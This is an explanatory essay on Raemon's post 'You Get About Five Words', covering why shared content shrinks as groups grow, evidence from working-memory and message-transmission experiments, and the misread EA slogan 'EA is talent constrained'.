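# Raemon's "You Have About Five Words": How Messages Shrink in Large Groups

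## What the post claims about group size and shared words

"You Have About Five Words" is a short essay from March 2019 about why large groups struggle to act on complicated ideas. Raemon claims that the more people a message has to coordinate, the less of it they will have in common, until only a slogan is left. Coordination here means many people acting on the same understanding of what to do. Raemon is Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He first posted the essay on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. He then copied it to LessWrong, where its title is now *You Get About Five Words* (2019).

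The idea came out of a conversation with Catherine Olsson, an AI researcher, whom Raemon credits with it in a follow-up, *You get about.… how many words exactly?* (2026). Olsson's off-the-cuff figure was four words for a group of 100,000 people. Raemon thought messages lost nuance in much smaller groups. EA had only about a thousand people at the time, and its important concepts were already losing their nuance, though he allowed that this was partly because the movement had so many to keep track of.

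Raemon first titled the essay "You have four words", which he came to see as an ironic mistake. A message degrades gracefully when its shortened form is still true enough and useful enough to act on. "Four words" degraded badly because readers remembered an exact number that he had never meant exactly, so he changed it to "about five". He opens the essay by warning that he made the numbers up or sourced them sketchily, and asks readers to take it "seriously but not literally".

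The post makes a general claim and a specific one. The general claim is that shared content, meaning the part of a message that nearly everyone in a group has taken in, shrinks as the group grows. The specific claim is that it shrinks to about five words once the group reaches the thousands. A reader could accept the general claim and reject the number. LessWrong lists more than eighty later posts and comments that link to *You Get About Five Words*, some of them from 2026.

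### From 4.3 million words to five

Raemon starts with two people talking. At 100 words a minute, a speaker says 6,000 words an hour, or 18,000 words in three hours of talk a day. Over a year of about 240 workdays, that comes to 4.3 million words. The listener can also ask questions, the speaker can clear up confusion as soon as it shows, and the two can change their plans quickly.

He extends this to groups of up to four, the most he thinks can have a real conversation. *Size and structure of freely forming conversational groups* (Dunbar, Duncan and Nettle, 1995) drew on data from various settings and put the upper limit for spontaneous conversation at about four people, apparently because of how people produce and detect speech. Raemon's own evidence is an anecdote about the small organisation he worked for, which considered hiring a fifth person, found this very costly and decided to wait.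 The research supports the number better than it supports the anecdote, since five colleagues can hold several smaller conversations in a day.

For a group of ten, Raemon replaces talk with reading. He thinks a leader can realistically ask ten people to read "a couple books" of 50,000 words each, and he gives the total as 200,000 words. Two such books would be 100,000 words, so either the sum is wrong or he had four books in mind. The difference matters little here. The larger loss in moving from talk to reading is that readers can't ask a book questions, so the writer has to guess in advance what will confuse them.

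A hundred people might each read a few books, but they won't all read the same ones. Their shared reading is more like several blog posts, or perhaps one book's worth if they like to read. A thousand people share a single blog post, which Raemon elsewhere puts at one or two thousand words, and thousands of people share about five words.

| Group size | Words the group can share | Fall from the row above |
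|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4.3 million | |
| 10 | 200,000 | about 22-fold |
| 100 | up to 50,000 | at least 4-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 25- to 50-fold, from the full 50,000 |
| Thousands | about 5 | 200- to 400-fold |

Raemon gives some reason for each of the earlier steps: people run out of time to talk, then lose the chance to ask questions, then stop reading the same things. The last step is by far the steepest, but Raemon gives no argument for it, which Daniel Filan also complained about in a review of the post.

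Raemon's five words for "thousands" of people is well below the trend in the essay's earlier figures. Between one person and 1,000, the allowance falls from 4.3 million words to roughly 1,500, or about fourteenfold for every tenfold rise in group size. At that rate, 10,000 people would share about 100 words and 100,000 people about seven, which is close to Olsson's guess of four words for 100,000. This extrapolation is weak evidence because it relies on invented numbers, but it suggests that the five can't come from the essay's arithmetic.

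A critic on the EA Forum asked whether 100,000 people get one word if thousands get five. A message can't have less than one word, so a rule that messages always shrink as the audience grows must fail at some point. Raemon later explained five as a floor. A message shrinks until a barely attentive person can hold it in mind at one moment, a limit he suspects comes from working memory, and then stops shrinking however many more people hear it. This is a reasonable answer to the critic, but it makes the number five depend on a claim about psychology that the original essay never makes.

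The group size at which the floor begins is even less certain. Raemon's list of group sizes ends at 10,000 people or more, but he says in the comments that he trusts it less than his list of word counts. He is sure only that at some point the allowance collapses to between three and six words.

### What a thousand people have read in common

Raemon later said he had written the essay too much as poetry, at the expense of clarity. When questioned in the comments, he restated its main point, that a nuanced message probably won't scale unless someone makes a special effort to make it scale. He also stressed that he was talking about what a large number of people have read in common, even if many of them have read a great deal. The follow-up limits the rule to listeners who at first have no motivation to work at understanding the speaker or to preserve the nuance.

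This claim is much more modest than the title suggests, and one of Raemon's examples shows why it is plausible. Suppose a book-length work reaches 1,000 people. He guesses that 100 of them read it, 10 to 50 of those carefully, while a couple of hundred skim it and the rest pick up a few key points secondhand. If two of the 1,000 are chosen at random, the chance that both have read the book is about 1% (100/1,000 times 99/999), and the chance that both read it carefully is at most a quarter of one percent. Two colleagues who work on the book's subject are much more likely to have both read it than a random pair. But a leader who wants all 1,000 people to act on the book can only count on them knowing the few key points.

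A commenter objected that LessWrong is a counterexample to this claim. The forum has thousands of readers, and the commenter guessed that two active ones picked at random would have about 100,000 words of reading in common. Many readers have read at least part of the Sequences, a collection of posts, over a million words long, that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote between 2007 and 2009.

The commenter's guess and Raemon's claim can both be true. If each active reader has read a random third of a million-word collection, two readers will share a ninth of it, or about 111,000 words, which is close to the commenter's figure. Each added reader cuts the overlap to a third, so ten readers will share about 17 words. The true overlap among ten readers must be far larger, because everyone starts with the same famous essays. Even so, the overlap between two people is a very poor guide to what a whole group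 shares.

Raemon replied that LessWrong and EA select for people who like to read, which puts them at the high end of how much a group their size can communicate. He said essays lose their nuance even there. He thought perhaps 100 or 200 people remembered what Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" had argued, while a thousand or more knew the phrase but misunderstood it.

### How large groups share more than a slogan

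The strongest counterexample in the comments on *You Get About Five Words* came from the user Benquo, who told Raemon that he was massively underestimating the upper bound. Benquo described a religious group of about two million people who recite a 245-word creed twice a day. They also meet weekly to read from an 80,000-word text, finishing it each year. Many members study a much longer body of commentary full-time.

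Raemon accepted that this works. When people read together in public and can see each other reading, social pressure can get them to absorb a long text, which a blog post can't do. The ritual spreads 80,000 words over 52 weeks, so members read about 1,500 words a week, the length of one blog post. The group asks for only that much at a time, but it keeps asking every week.

At Raemon's speaking rate, the creed alone takes each member about five minutes a day, or 30 hours a year, and the yearly reading adds another 13. Raemon named a different drawback, that the text becomes very hard to change. Anyone who wants to amend it has to build a movement, and that movement starts out with the same few words as everyone else unless the organisation has built in a way around this. Benquo conceded that Raemon might be closer to the truth about what a group can achieve within a single generation.

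The two also argued over a shorter creed, a neo-Nazi one of 14 words. Raemon replied that 14 is only half an order of magnitude above five and that the general point survives. That's fair, but if 14 words fits the claim, the limit isn't really five. A creed of 245 words is too long to explain by rounding, so Raemon needs the exception for special effort.

Other commenters pointed to employers, and one noted that Walmart directly coordinates 2.2 million people and the Boy Scouts 2.7 million. Another commenter thought these cases supported Raemon's claim, because Walmart needs most of its staff only to show up on time, count the money correctly, stock the shelves and sweep the floor, and each of those instructions is about four words long. The same goes for churches, where most members have never read the Bible but know they should attend.

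Raemon based his answer on a job he had at a supermarket. The store manager gave new staff a big speech that began and ended with the company's four virtues: integrity, respect, teamwork and responsibility. An experienced worker then spent several weeks showing him how to run a cash register and correcting his mistakes. Years later he still had some feel for the register, but he remembered only the four words from the speech, and probably only because he found them funny and wrote a song about them.

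On-the-job training teaches a very large workforce a great deal of detail through one person talking to another, as in the first row of the table. This takes a lot of the trainer's time. Even half an hour of talk a day for three weeks comes to 45,000 words, nearly a book, and someone has to repeat it for every recruit. Most of what recruits learn is also specific to their job, so a cashier and a baker in the same shop learn little in common beyond the virtues.

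One commenter raised the harder case of credit cards. Every card payment relies on pages of contract, which rely on volumes of law and a long history of social norms, yet many millions of people use cards without trouble. The commenter argued that hierarchies and groups with shared information can greatly increase Raemon's numbers. Raemon agreed, but said that nobody can rely on a hierarchy they haven't deliberately built. He added that most companies never fully stop communication from breaking down as they grow.

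When Benquo asked how the theory could allow for law at all, Raemon answered that law has failed in one respect, because it has grown so large that no one can know all of it and only specialists know most of it. Ordinary people therefore can't tell which laws they are breaking, which Raemon said invites abuse.

Still, the credit card seems to weaken part of the original essay. Cardholders share only something like "tap the card, pay the bill", while lawyers and banks know the contracts and other details, as Raemon's claim about shared content predicts. But he also wrote that the limit affects how complicated a coordinated effort people can attempt, and here a very complicated effort succeeds with almost no shared content because different people know different parts of it. A commenter called Dagon came close to this point when he said that his reaction changed radically if he replaced "coordinate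 with" by "communicate a nuanced belief to". Raemon replied that he meant the limit to apply to how much nuance a group's coordination can use, not to how many people can coordinate. On that reading, the five-word limit matters most when every member has to understand the same subtle thing, and much less when a few specialists can understand it on everyone's behalf.

Checklists are an easier way to divide up the knowledge. A commenter called Romeo suggested thinking of the limit as room for a few feedback loops, or habits that people repeat and correct as they go. One of those habits can be using a checklist that points people to the others, so that members need to remember only to use the list. But that instruction can get lost in a large group like any other message, and a long or optional list soon becomes a reference document that people consult only when they happen to remember it.

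A subtler drawback is that people can follow a procedure without understanding it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by researchers Miton and Jackson, who credit checklists, simplified interfaces and "sterile cockpit" rules with making flying much safer. But simplified interfaces also lead more people to operate technology whose workings they don't understand. Miton considers the trade worthwhile. It probably is for a pilot, but it would appeal less to a movement that wanted its members to understand something.

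Incentives also get people to read more. One commenter observed that medical students digest millions of words because they face exams soon and hope for good salaries and status later. Amazon makes its senior leaders read narrative memos, which another commenter put at about the level of several blog posts. Both methods work on people an institution has already selected and can reward. Someone without an institution can use the five words to invite people to read more, as Raemon suggests in *You get about.… how many words exactly?*. His example, "Read the Bible, it'll change your life", is seven words long and has in some cases got many more across, though people who don't take up the invitation get only those seven.

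The newest proposal in the comments is to have a language model do the explaining. A leader would have the full 4.3-million-word conversation with the model, which would then have similarly long conversations with every member of the organisation in parallel. It would address each person's confusions and pass any new ones back to the leader. The commenter doubted that members would keep talking to the model for long enough, at least until models became more entertaining.

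That doubt seems right. The model would remove the limit on the speaker's time, but hearing 4.3 million words at 100 words a minute would take each listener 720 hours, or 720,000 hours in total for 1,000 members. Most messages need only a small fraction of that, and for those the proposal looks much more promising, because it would let members of a large group ask questions, which by Raemon's arithmetic they can no longer do at ten people. But each member would hear a somewhat different explanation, and people who mean to act together need some assurance that the others came away with the same understanding.

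## Why messages get shorter as they spread

Raemon gave his reasons for a floor of about five words only after publishing the essay, first in LessWrong's review of its 2019 posts and then at more length in his February 2026 follow-up, *You get about.… how many words exactly?*.

### One moment of attention

Raemon starts with a listener who has no particular reason to care about a message. That listener gives it only a moment of attention, so it has to fit into working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Psychologists measure working memory in chunks, which are units it treats as single items, such as a familiar word, name or phrase. Raemon puts the capacity at about five chunks, having seen reports of four to seven, and he thinks a chunk is much the same as a word when people are talking to each other.

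For a message to spread, the listener has to take it in, remember it and repeat it to someone else, usually while making a point of their own. That point needs room too, and Raemon guesses that five to seven words may then shrink to two or three.

His example begins as "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone", where ML is machine learning, the usual way of building AI today. People shorten this to "AI will kill us", and then to "AI doom". The first cut probably loses the most meaning. The original is about what one kind of AI, far more capable than people, would do if someone built it, whereas "AI will kill us" is an unconditional prediction about all AI. "AI doom" leaves out the killing, and a listener could take it to mean mass unemployment. But people can easily use it in a sentence, including those who think the worry is silly.

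The example ends at two words, which seems to conflict with a rule about five. According to Raemon, a message can be five words long when the listener is thinking about nothing else, but only two or three when it is part of someone else's argument. Most messages spread because people use them to make their own points, so the smaller number seems more relevant.

A commenter on the original essay had already suggested a similar limit for actions, of about seven chunks, and added that a plan which uses all seven leaves people none for unusual cases. Jargon, training and checklists help because they pack a long instruction into fewer chunks.

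Raemon says he is "much less confident about the exact mechanism than the empirical takeaway". During the review, he was fairly confident that messages to the largest audiences are limited to five words, give or take two, partly because of the memory research and the slogans he had seen spread.

### Whether five chunks means five words

Daniel Filan's review had prompted much of this. Filan thought the essay had a true and important core, which is that as a message reaches more people, it reaches people who are less willing to work at understanding it and too far away to ask questions or hear the speaker's tone of voice. But he found no justification for the numbers. He asked why the limit was five words and not ten, whether "about" allowed for a factor of two or a hundred, whether the limit started at hundreds of people or at millions, and whether it shrank further for billions. He concluded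 that a careful reader should believe the essay only if they trusted its author, and he didn't count it among the best posts of 2019.

Working memory roughly explains why the limit is five words and why it stops shrinking however large the audience gets. But it doesn't explain why the limit begins at thousands of people, because one bored listener has the same working memory as each of ten thousand. Group size must matter in some other way, most likely because larger groups contain more people who don't care, which is Filan's own explanation of the core claim. If so, a writer might get about five words across to a dozen bored people and many more to ten thousand enthusiasts.

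Filan's strongest objection was that a chunk can be much bigger than a word. If people can hold five concepts, and each can take several words to express, the limit is much looser than five words. Raemon answered that a concept people use often tends to get its own word. He thought of words as chunks that someone has named, and allowed that people also think in chunks without names, as an inventor might with a half-formed idea. Filan then asked whether five chunks would allow more than five words. Raemon said yes, although he had heard that the number of chunks might be nearer four. He later added that he wasn't sure why he had agreed, since the only chunks people can easily pass on are, in practice, words.

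The concession seems better than the later doubt, based on one of Raemon's comparisons. "Politics is the mindkiller" and "Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples" are both four words long. He counts the first as two chunks, because people fill in "is" and "the" without effort, and the second as more like four. If four words can take up two chunks or four, word count is a poor measure of what a listener can hold. Raemon also thinks that a popular phrase can eventually become a single chunk. A commenter on the follow-up gave the example of "yes in my backyard", a slogan for building more homes, which people who know it treat as one idea.

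Raemon replied that even a phrase that counts as one chunk takes up space in a sentence, which makes the sentence harder to read when it is only one step in a longer argument. He wasn't sure whether this was another effect of working memory or a separate limit.

The same commenter saw a drawback in turning a slogan into one chunk. People simplify it, and it picks up connotations that differ from person to person. This matters for coordination because a thousand people can all know a phrase and still disagree about how to act on it.

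### What memory experiments measure

Psychologists' estimates fit Raemon's range of four to seven chunks fairly well. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed a wide range of experiments and put the average capacity at about four chunks. The older figure of seven comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan thinks Miller probably meant his "magical number" as a rhetorical device, and Raemon didn't mean his number exactly either.

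Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks in use. For example, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are hard to recall as twelve unrelated letters, but someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

Cowan's limit of four appears only under tightly controlled conditions. Experimenters have to stop people from grouping or rehearsing the items, for example by making them repeat a single word over and over. When people are free to group and rehearse, they often recall more. Slogan writers try to make grouping easier by picking words that go together, so Cowan's four is a bad guide to how many words a slogan can have.

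The number of chunks is also still in dispute. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including some in which there is no fixed capacity and memories simply fade with time or interfere with each other. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) use five experiments to try to reconcile estimates ranging from about three to about seven. In one task, people saw coloured squares for a fraction of a second and judged whether one had changed colour. In another, they had to respond to every relevant feature of a figure. The estimated capacity was one unit higher in the figure task than in the squares task. They conclude that both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that carrying out the squares task uses one unit of it.

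*Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task* reports the most direct test of Filan's objection. Researchers trained people to associate certain pairs of words, then asked them to recall lists containing those pairs. Training clearly raised the number of words people recalled correctly, but the number of chunks, counting a learned pair as one, stayed about the same. So Filan was right that a fixed number of chunks doesn't mean a fixed number of words.

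An experiment with sentences gives some idea of how many words this might allow. In 2008 Gilchrist, Cowan and Naveh-Benjamin played lists of sentences to 24 young and 24 older adults and asked them to repeat as much as they could. The short sentences had three to five words, such as "Don't scare your brother". The older adults forgot more sentences entirely, but recalled about as much of each of the others as the young adults did. Dembowski's *Effects of Ageing on Working Memory Capacity* summarises the experiment and illustrates a chunk as one, two or three words. Four such chunks would hold between four and twelve words, so five is near the bottom of the range.

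Oberauer's *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (2019) also includes a number very close to Raemon's. Oberauer observes that people easily repeat a sentence of four to six words after a second, but begin to struggle when it gets long and convoluted. This is only an opening remark, and repeating a sentence word for word is harder than passing on its gist. In his experiments, people remembered lists of words. They mostly made mistakes by confusing one word on the list with another, and very rarely picked a word that wasn't on it. Oberauer concludes that working memory limits memory for the links between items more than memory for the items themselves. If this carries over to slogans, listeners may keep the key words and lose track of how they fit together.

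Word order also affects recall. Schwering and MacDonald found that students recalled unfamiliar pairs of nouns better when they heard them in an order that resembled ordinary language than in the reverse order. One message can therefore be harder to remember than another of the same length, which is another reason to doubt any exact word count.

### How much people cut when they retell

Memory tests like these last seconds or minutes and involve one person at a time. To study how messages spread, researchers use transmission chains, experiments in which each person retells what they heard to the next person.

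Carlson (2019), in *Through the Grapevine*, gives the clearest figures on length. In July 2015, 150 people read a 1,659-word news article about the American presidential candidates, and each wrote a message telling others about the candidates. Another 150 people each read one of these messages and wrote their own, and 150 more did the same with the second group's messages. The messages averaged 52.9 words in the first group, 46.8 in the second and 43.1 in the third. The first group cut about 97% of the article, while each later group cut only about a tenth of the previous group's length. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant.

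If each further retelling also removed a tenth, the message would need about 20 more retellings to reach five words, though three data points are far too few for a forecast. Most of the loss happened when someone first turned an article into a message. After that, people mostly passed on what they got, which looks very different from a rapid collapse to a slogan.

Raemon could fairly answer that Carlson's participants were more motivated than the listeners he has in mind. They had signed up for a study, and Carlson had asked them to read as if they were trying to learn about the candidates. Someone who half-hears the same news might pass on much less. But Carlson gave participants no incentive to write thoroughly, and they still wrote over 40 words. The result is evidence against messages shrinking to about five words when people pay ordinary attention, but it doesn't show what happens when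 they pay almost none.

In Carlson's later study, 492 people read a news agency's article about economic growth and described it in a message. Their messages averaged 37 words, while news articles about the same figures averaged 583 and the official report had 1,681. A separate experiment tested what people learn from such messages. People who read a message learned significantly less than people who read the article, but those whose message came from someone both like-minded and knowledgeable learned the same facts as the article's readers, at least among the facts Carlson tested.

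In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts along similar chains and tracked the texts' length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity. They found attractors, states that texts drift towards over repeated retellings, and studied how these depend on the starting text, the instructions, and the model and its size. This is close to a search for the length at which messages stop shrinking, but a length that depends on the instructions isn't a fixed limit. Language models can also take in thousands of words at once, so if their messages still shrink, the cause can't be a human memory limit of four or five chunks.

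### Which parts survive

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier ran the longest human chains in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), which used 15 chains of up to ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial, and then discussed it face to face with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The conversations had no time limit, and listeners could ask anything.

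Even under these generous conditions, people lost most of the content. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second passed on 13. Only three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that people had added on the way. Each of these five pieces takes several words to state, so they don't correspond to Raemon's five words. Across all the chains, losses were heavier at the start, and then the chance that a piece of information disappeared at the next step settled at about 20%. The researchers don't report a message size at which people stopped losing information.

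The differences between chains matter more for coordination. On average, 53% of what one chain's first speaker said was missing from what another chain's first speaker said. By the tenth position, this had risen to 87%. One chain had come to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage. If two people at the ends of different chains each knew five things about triclosan, they would have, on average, less than one of them in common. This is good evidence for Raemon's general claim that shared content shrinks, and it doesn't depend on anyone's message being short. A slogan that everyone repeated exactly would give these people more in common than their longer messages did.

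Moussaïd and colleagues also estimated, from curves fitted to their data, that about 24% of the negative statements remained at the tenth position but only 11% of the positive ones. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and people who thought it less dangerous did the reverse. People therefore passed on an impression of how dangerous triclosan was better than they passed on the facts behind it.

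A commenter on Raemon's follow-up gave a similar example from politics, the protest song "Mury". It began as a Catalan song about overthrowing oppressors. The Polish version added a warning that people can use the language of liberation to justify new oppression. Polish protesters took up the song but more or less skipped the warning, which frustrated its author.

Working memory can't easily explain this, since people can learn a whole song and a tune makes the words easier to remember. It seems more likely that the protesters kept the part that served them. If so, they dropped the warning because they didn't want to sing it, and a shorter one might have been dropped too.

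In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West studied how accurate messages remain as people shorten them. Online workers shortened 16 abstracts of about 2,000 characters from a leading medical journal in five steps, to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, or roughly ten words. Each abstract went through eight chains. Other workers shortened the original directly to each length, so the researchers could separate the damage caused by retelling from that caused by cutting. Because the researchers set the lengths, the experiment can't show how short people would have made the messages if left to choose.

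It does show that equally short messages can differ greatly in quality. At a given length, summaries from chains were about 25 percentage points less likely to state an abstract's conclusion correctly than summaries written directly from the original. The conclusion suffered more than any other part, although readers need it most, while less important details about a study's participants often survived. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed after the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in one chain contradicted this finding.

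Retelling did less harm when an earlier summary was good. When a worker started from the best summary of the previous round, the new version kept most kinds of fact at least as well as one written from the abstract, but it kept the conclusion less well. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases lost less meaning in later steps.

People in Carlson's chains about the candidates rarely introduced outright falsehoods. They mostly replaced specific details with vaguer ones, so that "17 Republicans are running" became "many Republicans are running". The vaguer version is true and still useful to someone who only wants a rough idea of the race. The medical conclusions lost much more of their meaning, perhaps because, unlike the number of candidates, they depended on a qualification.

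Two newer projects study meaning and emphasis in chains of language models. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) passed 20 texts through 15 copies of GPT-3.5, an old model, and measured how well each version preserved the meaning. One condition removed every instruction to be accurate, which is about as close as a model gets to Raemon's listener who doesn't care about the nuance. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) ended each chain with human readers and measured how the models' retellings affected the readers' perception, trust and judgment. Neither project tests whether messages stop shrinking at some minimum number of words.

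Retelling damages messages, which gives some support to Raemon's idea of using the five words to get people to read more, as a clickbait headline does. Such an invitation motivates some previously unmotivated listeners and sends them back to the original. The workers in the medical experiment were much more likely to get the conclusion right from the original than from a retelling. The invitation would probably do little for the people who skipped the warning in "Mury", because they already had the longer message in front of them.

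## What effective altruists learned from "EA is talent constrained"

Raemon had the misreading of "EA is talent constrained" in mind when he wrote *You Get About Five Words*. EA organisations were short of people with certain rare skills, and thought this mattered more than a shortage of money. People shortened this to the slogan in conversation. Raemon recalled in July 2019 that many took it to mean that any reasonably talented person could expect an EA organisation to need and hire them, and that a backlash followed.

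### What the four words left out

The argument goes back to *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which Benjamin Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good. He thought effective altruists put too much effort into earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) and too little into learning the skills their causes lacked.

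Todd defines a cause as constrained by a particular type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than a donation the size of that worker's salary. For example, 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much yearly funding they would trade for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. We can infer little from their answers about the value of an average researcher.

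In the article, Todd listed the skills he had in mind, from AI safety research to getting 100,000 malaria nets distributed in Africa, and warned that only a fraction of people can fill any one gap. But he also wrote that most of the causes EA supported were "more talent constrained than funding constrained", without specifying which talent, so the slogan wasn't purely the readers' invention. Raemon called the article relatively nuanced, but on rereading it he wasn't sure it spelled out the distinction that later caused the trouble. A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong said that official surveys of EA organisations still contrasted "talent constrained" with "funding constrained" in 2017.

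Todd followed up in November 2018 with 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, where he corrected nine misconceptions and admitted that the confusion was "partly our fault". The most important correction is that a talent gap often exists because the need is so specific. It may therefore be evidence that most people can't easily contribute, which is close to the opposite of what job seekers had understood.

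| | 2015 article | 2018 clarification | "EA is talent constrained" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Particular types of talent | Specific skills, ideally described down to the kind of person | Talent |
| Where | Most EA causes, with factory farming the main exception | Different skills in each problem area | All of EA |
| Value of money | Still useful, but usually less so than the right person | Still useful, and some areas need it more | Left out |
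| Chance of a job | Only some people fit each gap | Typically 1–10% of applicants | Left out |

Under the clarification's second definition, an organisation is talent constrained when someone who could get a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. The slogan also drops the condition that the person could get the job.

A pseudonymous applicant described the result in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (February 2019). The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In 12 months they applied for 20 positions, withdrew from three, and got no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, including 50 hours for one research programme. The applicant wrote that they sometimes felt they were hearing that EA badly needed people and then, 20 applications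 later, "we meant capable people. Not you." They stressed that nobody had literally said this.

By 80,000 Hours' own figures, this outcome was unremarkable. If each application had an independent 1–10% chance of success, someone who made 17 would have a 17–84% chance of being rejected every time. A strong candidate should beat the average, but 80,000 Hours pointed out that even an organisation three times keener than usual to hire would accept only 3–30% of applicants. The talent gaps could still be real. A commenter on the applicant's post had won a place on a research programme that the applicant had spent 50 hours applying to.

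One person's experience can't show how many others misread the phrase. But the applicant knew several similar people who had applied for at least five EA positions and failed every time, and 80,000 Hours had independently noticed "increasing confusion". The applicant looked only at jobs in long-term future work, EA movement building and support work such as grant-making, so the account may not apply to fields like global health.

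80,000 Hours added a note to the 2015 article only in April 2019, warning that it might mislead people who didn't also read the clarification. Slogans also leave out when they were true. Todd had already observed in 2018 that some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew more good applicants than organisations could tell apart. By August 2021, 80,000 Hours had added a second note about how the balance between funding and people had changed. People have kept arguing about the phrase. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, an EA Forum discussion, one participant thought that most applicants could do most EA jobs well enough.

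80,000 Hours said it would aim to replace "talent constraints" with a more specific phrase, usually one about which skills were most needed. A phrase like "EA needs specific rare skills" would have been only one word longer than the original slogan. A reader who remembered only that would at least have a reason to ask which skills, though many talented people would assume they had them.

### Raemon's advice to writers and readers

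Raemon's essay doesn't mention talent constraints or give advice. He did both in the July 2019 discussion on LessWrong, and conceded that he probably should have done so in the essay.

He advised writers to keep the detail but make sure the idea degrades gracefully, so that its simplified version is still useful. Some ideas predictably do harm once people reduce them to their title or most memorable line, and he thought preventing this was important enough that communities should hold their leading thinkers accountable for it. He compared ideas to water running downhill towards simplicity, which writers can't stop but can direct by shaping the hill.

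For "EA is talent constrained", this would have meant writing the short version first and asking what someone would do if they read nothing else. Caveats further down the page don't help someone who only hears the title from a friend.

Readers should also assume by default that they and the people around them have missed some of the detail, make sure they understand an idea before passing it on, and check what a writer said before getting angry. Checking would have helped only partly in this case, because a job seeker who went back to the 2015 article would have found the lists of specific skills, but also a good deal of encouragement and no acceptance rates.

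Raemon gave himself as an example of how much a careful reader forgets. He had thought hard about "Effective Altruism is self-recommending", a critical post by Benquo, written detailed responses to it and run a meetup partly inspired by it. A year later, he remembered only that the post had compared GiveWell, which recommends charities, to a Ponzi scheme, and that this was bad. He no longer remembered why the comparison mattered or how the principle was meant to generalise.

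Benquo drew a different lesson from this. He didn't see how better-compressed writing could do much for anyone else if such an engaged reader retained so little. People had run the Apollo programme and learned to do heart surgery reliably, neither of which can be done through a series of five-word commands, so he thought it more promising to recover the skills that had made this possible. Raemon guessed in reply that fewer than a hundred people, and perhaps closer to ten, had understood anything like the whole of Apollo, and he offered to bet about $50 on it if they could agree on how to check.

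### Who answers for the five-word summary

Benquo mainly objected to the essay's emphasis. He thought its unstated conclusion was "and therefore we should coordinate around simpler slogans". He wanted it to conclude instead that groups should grow more carefully and be uncompromising about some kinds of quality control. He also felt that Raemon kept recommending ways to mobilise people at the expense of proper discussion.

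Raemon replied that "scale up more carefully" was a reasonable summary of his point, although he had been thinking more of the specific ways a growing group can go wrong. His view and Benquo's were closer than they had seemed. Benquo had filled in a conclusion the essay left out, much as job seekers had filled in what "talent constrained" meant for them.

Another commenter objected to holding all thinkers accountable for misunderstandings of their ideas. The commenter argued that someone building a mass movement is responsible for "the monster spawned by the five-word summary of your manifesto", because a leader's job includes dealing with people who retain only five words. But an intellectual's job, on this view, is to get the theory right and explain it clearly to anyone with the time and inclination to learn. Both tasks are hard enough without having to prevent misunderstandings among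 people who won't make the effort. The commenter thought the tragedy of EA and the LessWrong community was that they had tried to be both mass movements and intellectually serious, and had realised too late how much these goals conflict.

Raemon agreed that his advice applied more to mass movements. He thought EA was more like a mass movement than LessWrong, which he thought had only 100 to 200 serious contributors. A theorist writing for about ten colleagues could expect them to read a few books' worth of material. But he thought simplifying could be worth it even for a pure theorist, because more people could then find mistakes in the work or build on it.

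The commenter's division works well for a physicist but fits 80,000 Hours badly. Its article presents research, with a definition, counter-arguments and a footnote on incentives, but also gives career advice to thousands of strangers. It seems fairer to assign responsibility by what writers ask readers to do than by the writers' jobs. Someone who publishes advice hoping many people will act on it should be responsible for the version they are likely to act on, at least where the misreading is easy to foresee.

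The same commenter asked Raemon why he treated so many problems as coordination problems, in which people must make the same choice and not just a good one. The commenter imagined two worlds. In the first, hunters who go after a stag get nothing unless everyone joins in. In the second, n stag hunters bring home n^1.1 stags, so ten hunters get about 12.6 stags, or 1.26 each, while a hunter working alone gets one. Cooperation still helps in the second world, but it's usually not worth making everyone adopt a worse theory of hunting just so they share the same one. The commenter suspected that real life was mostly like the second world.

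Raemon thought the truth was often in between, at least for a group's norms. If people push different norms in the same space, they annoy and confuse each other even though nothing collapses. The commenter accepted this but said it described a different game, in which people who want different things must find a way to live together. Raemon agreed this might be a better way to put it.

Career advice resembles the all-or-nothing hunt even less, because it goes wrong if everyone makes the same choice. Todd's article had come close to saying so. Anyone can fill a funding gap, since one person's money is as good as another's, but with talent gaps "everyone should be doing something different". "Give to this charity" therefore works quite well as a short message, because it is right for nearly everyone who hears it. "EA is talent constrained" worked less well because the people who heard it needed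 different instructions.

### Choosing the channel

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA's conferences and its main website, had already adopted a policy close to Benquo's. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) argued that people building the movement should prefer ways of spreading ideas that preserve nuance. He rated a channel by how many ideas it has room for, how much detail it allows, whether its audience is open to changing their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust the message in response to feedback. A long personal conversation does well by these criteria, while a heated political argument on Twitter fails all four.

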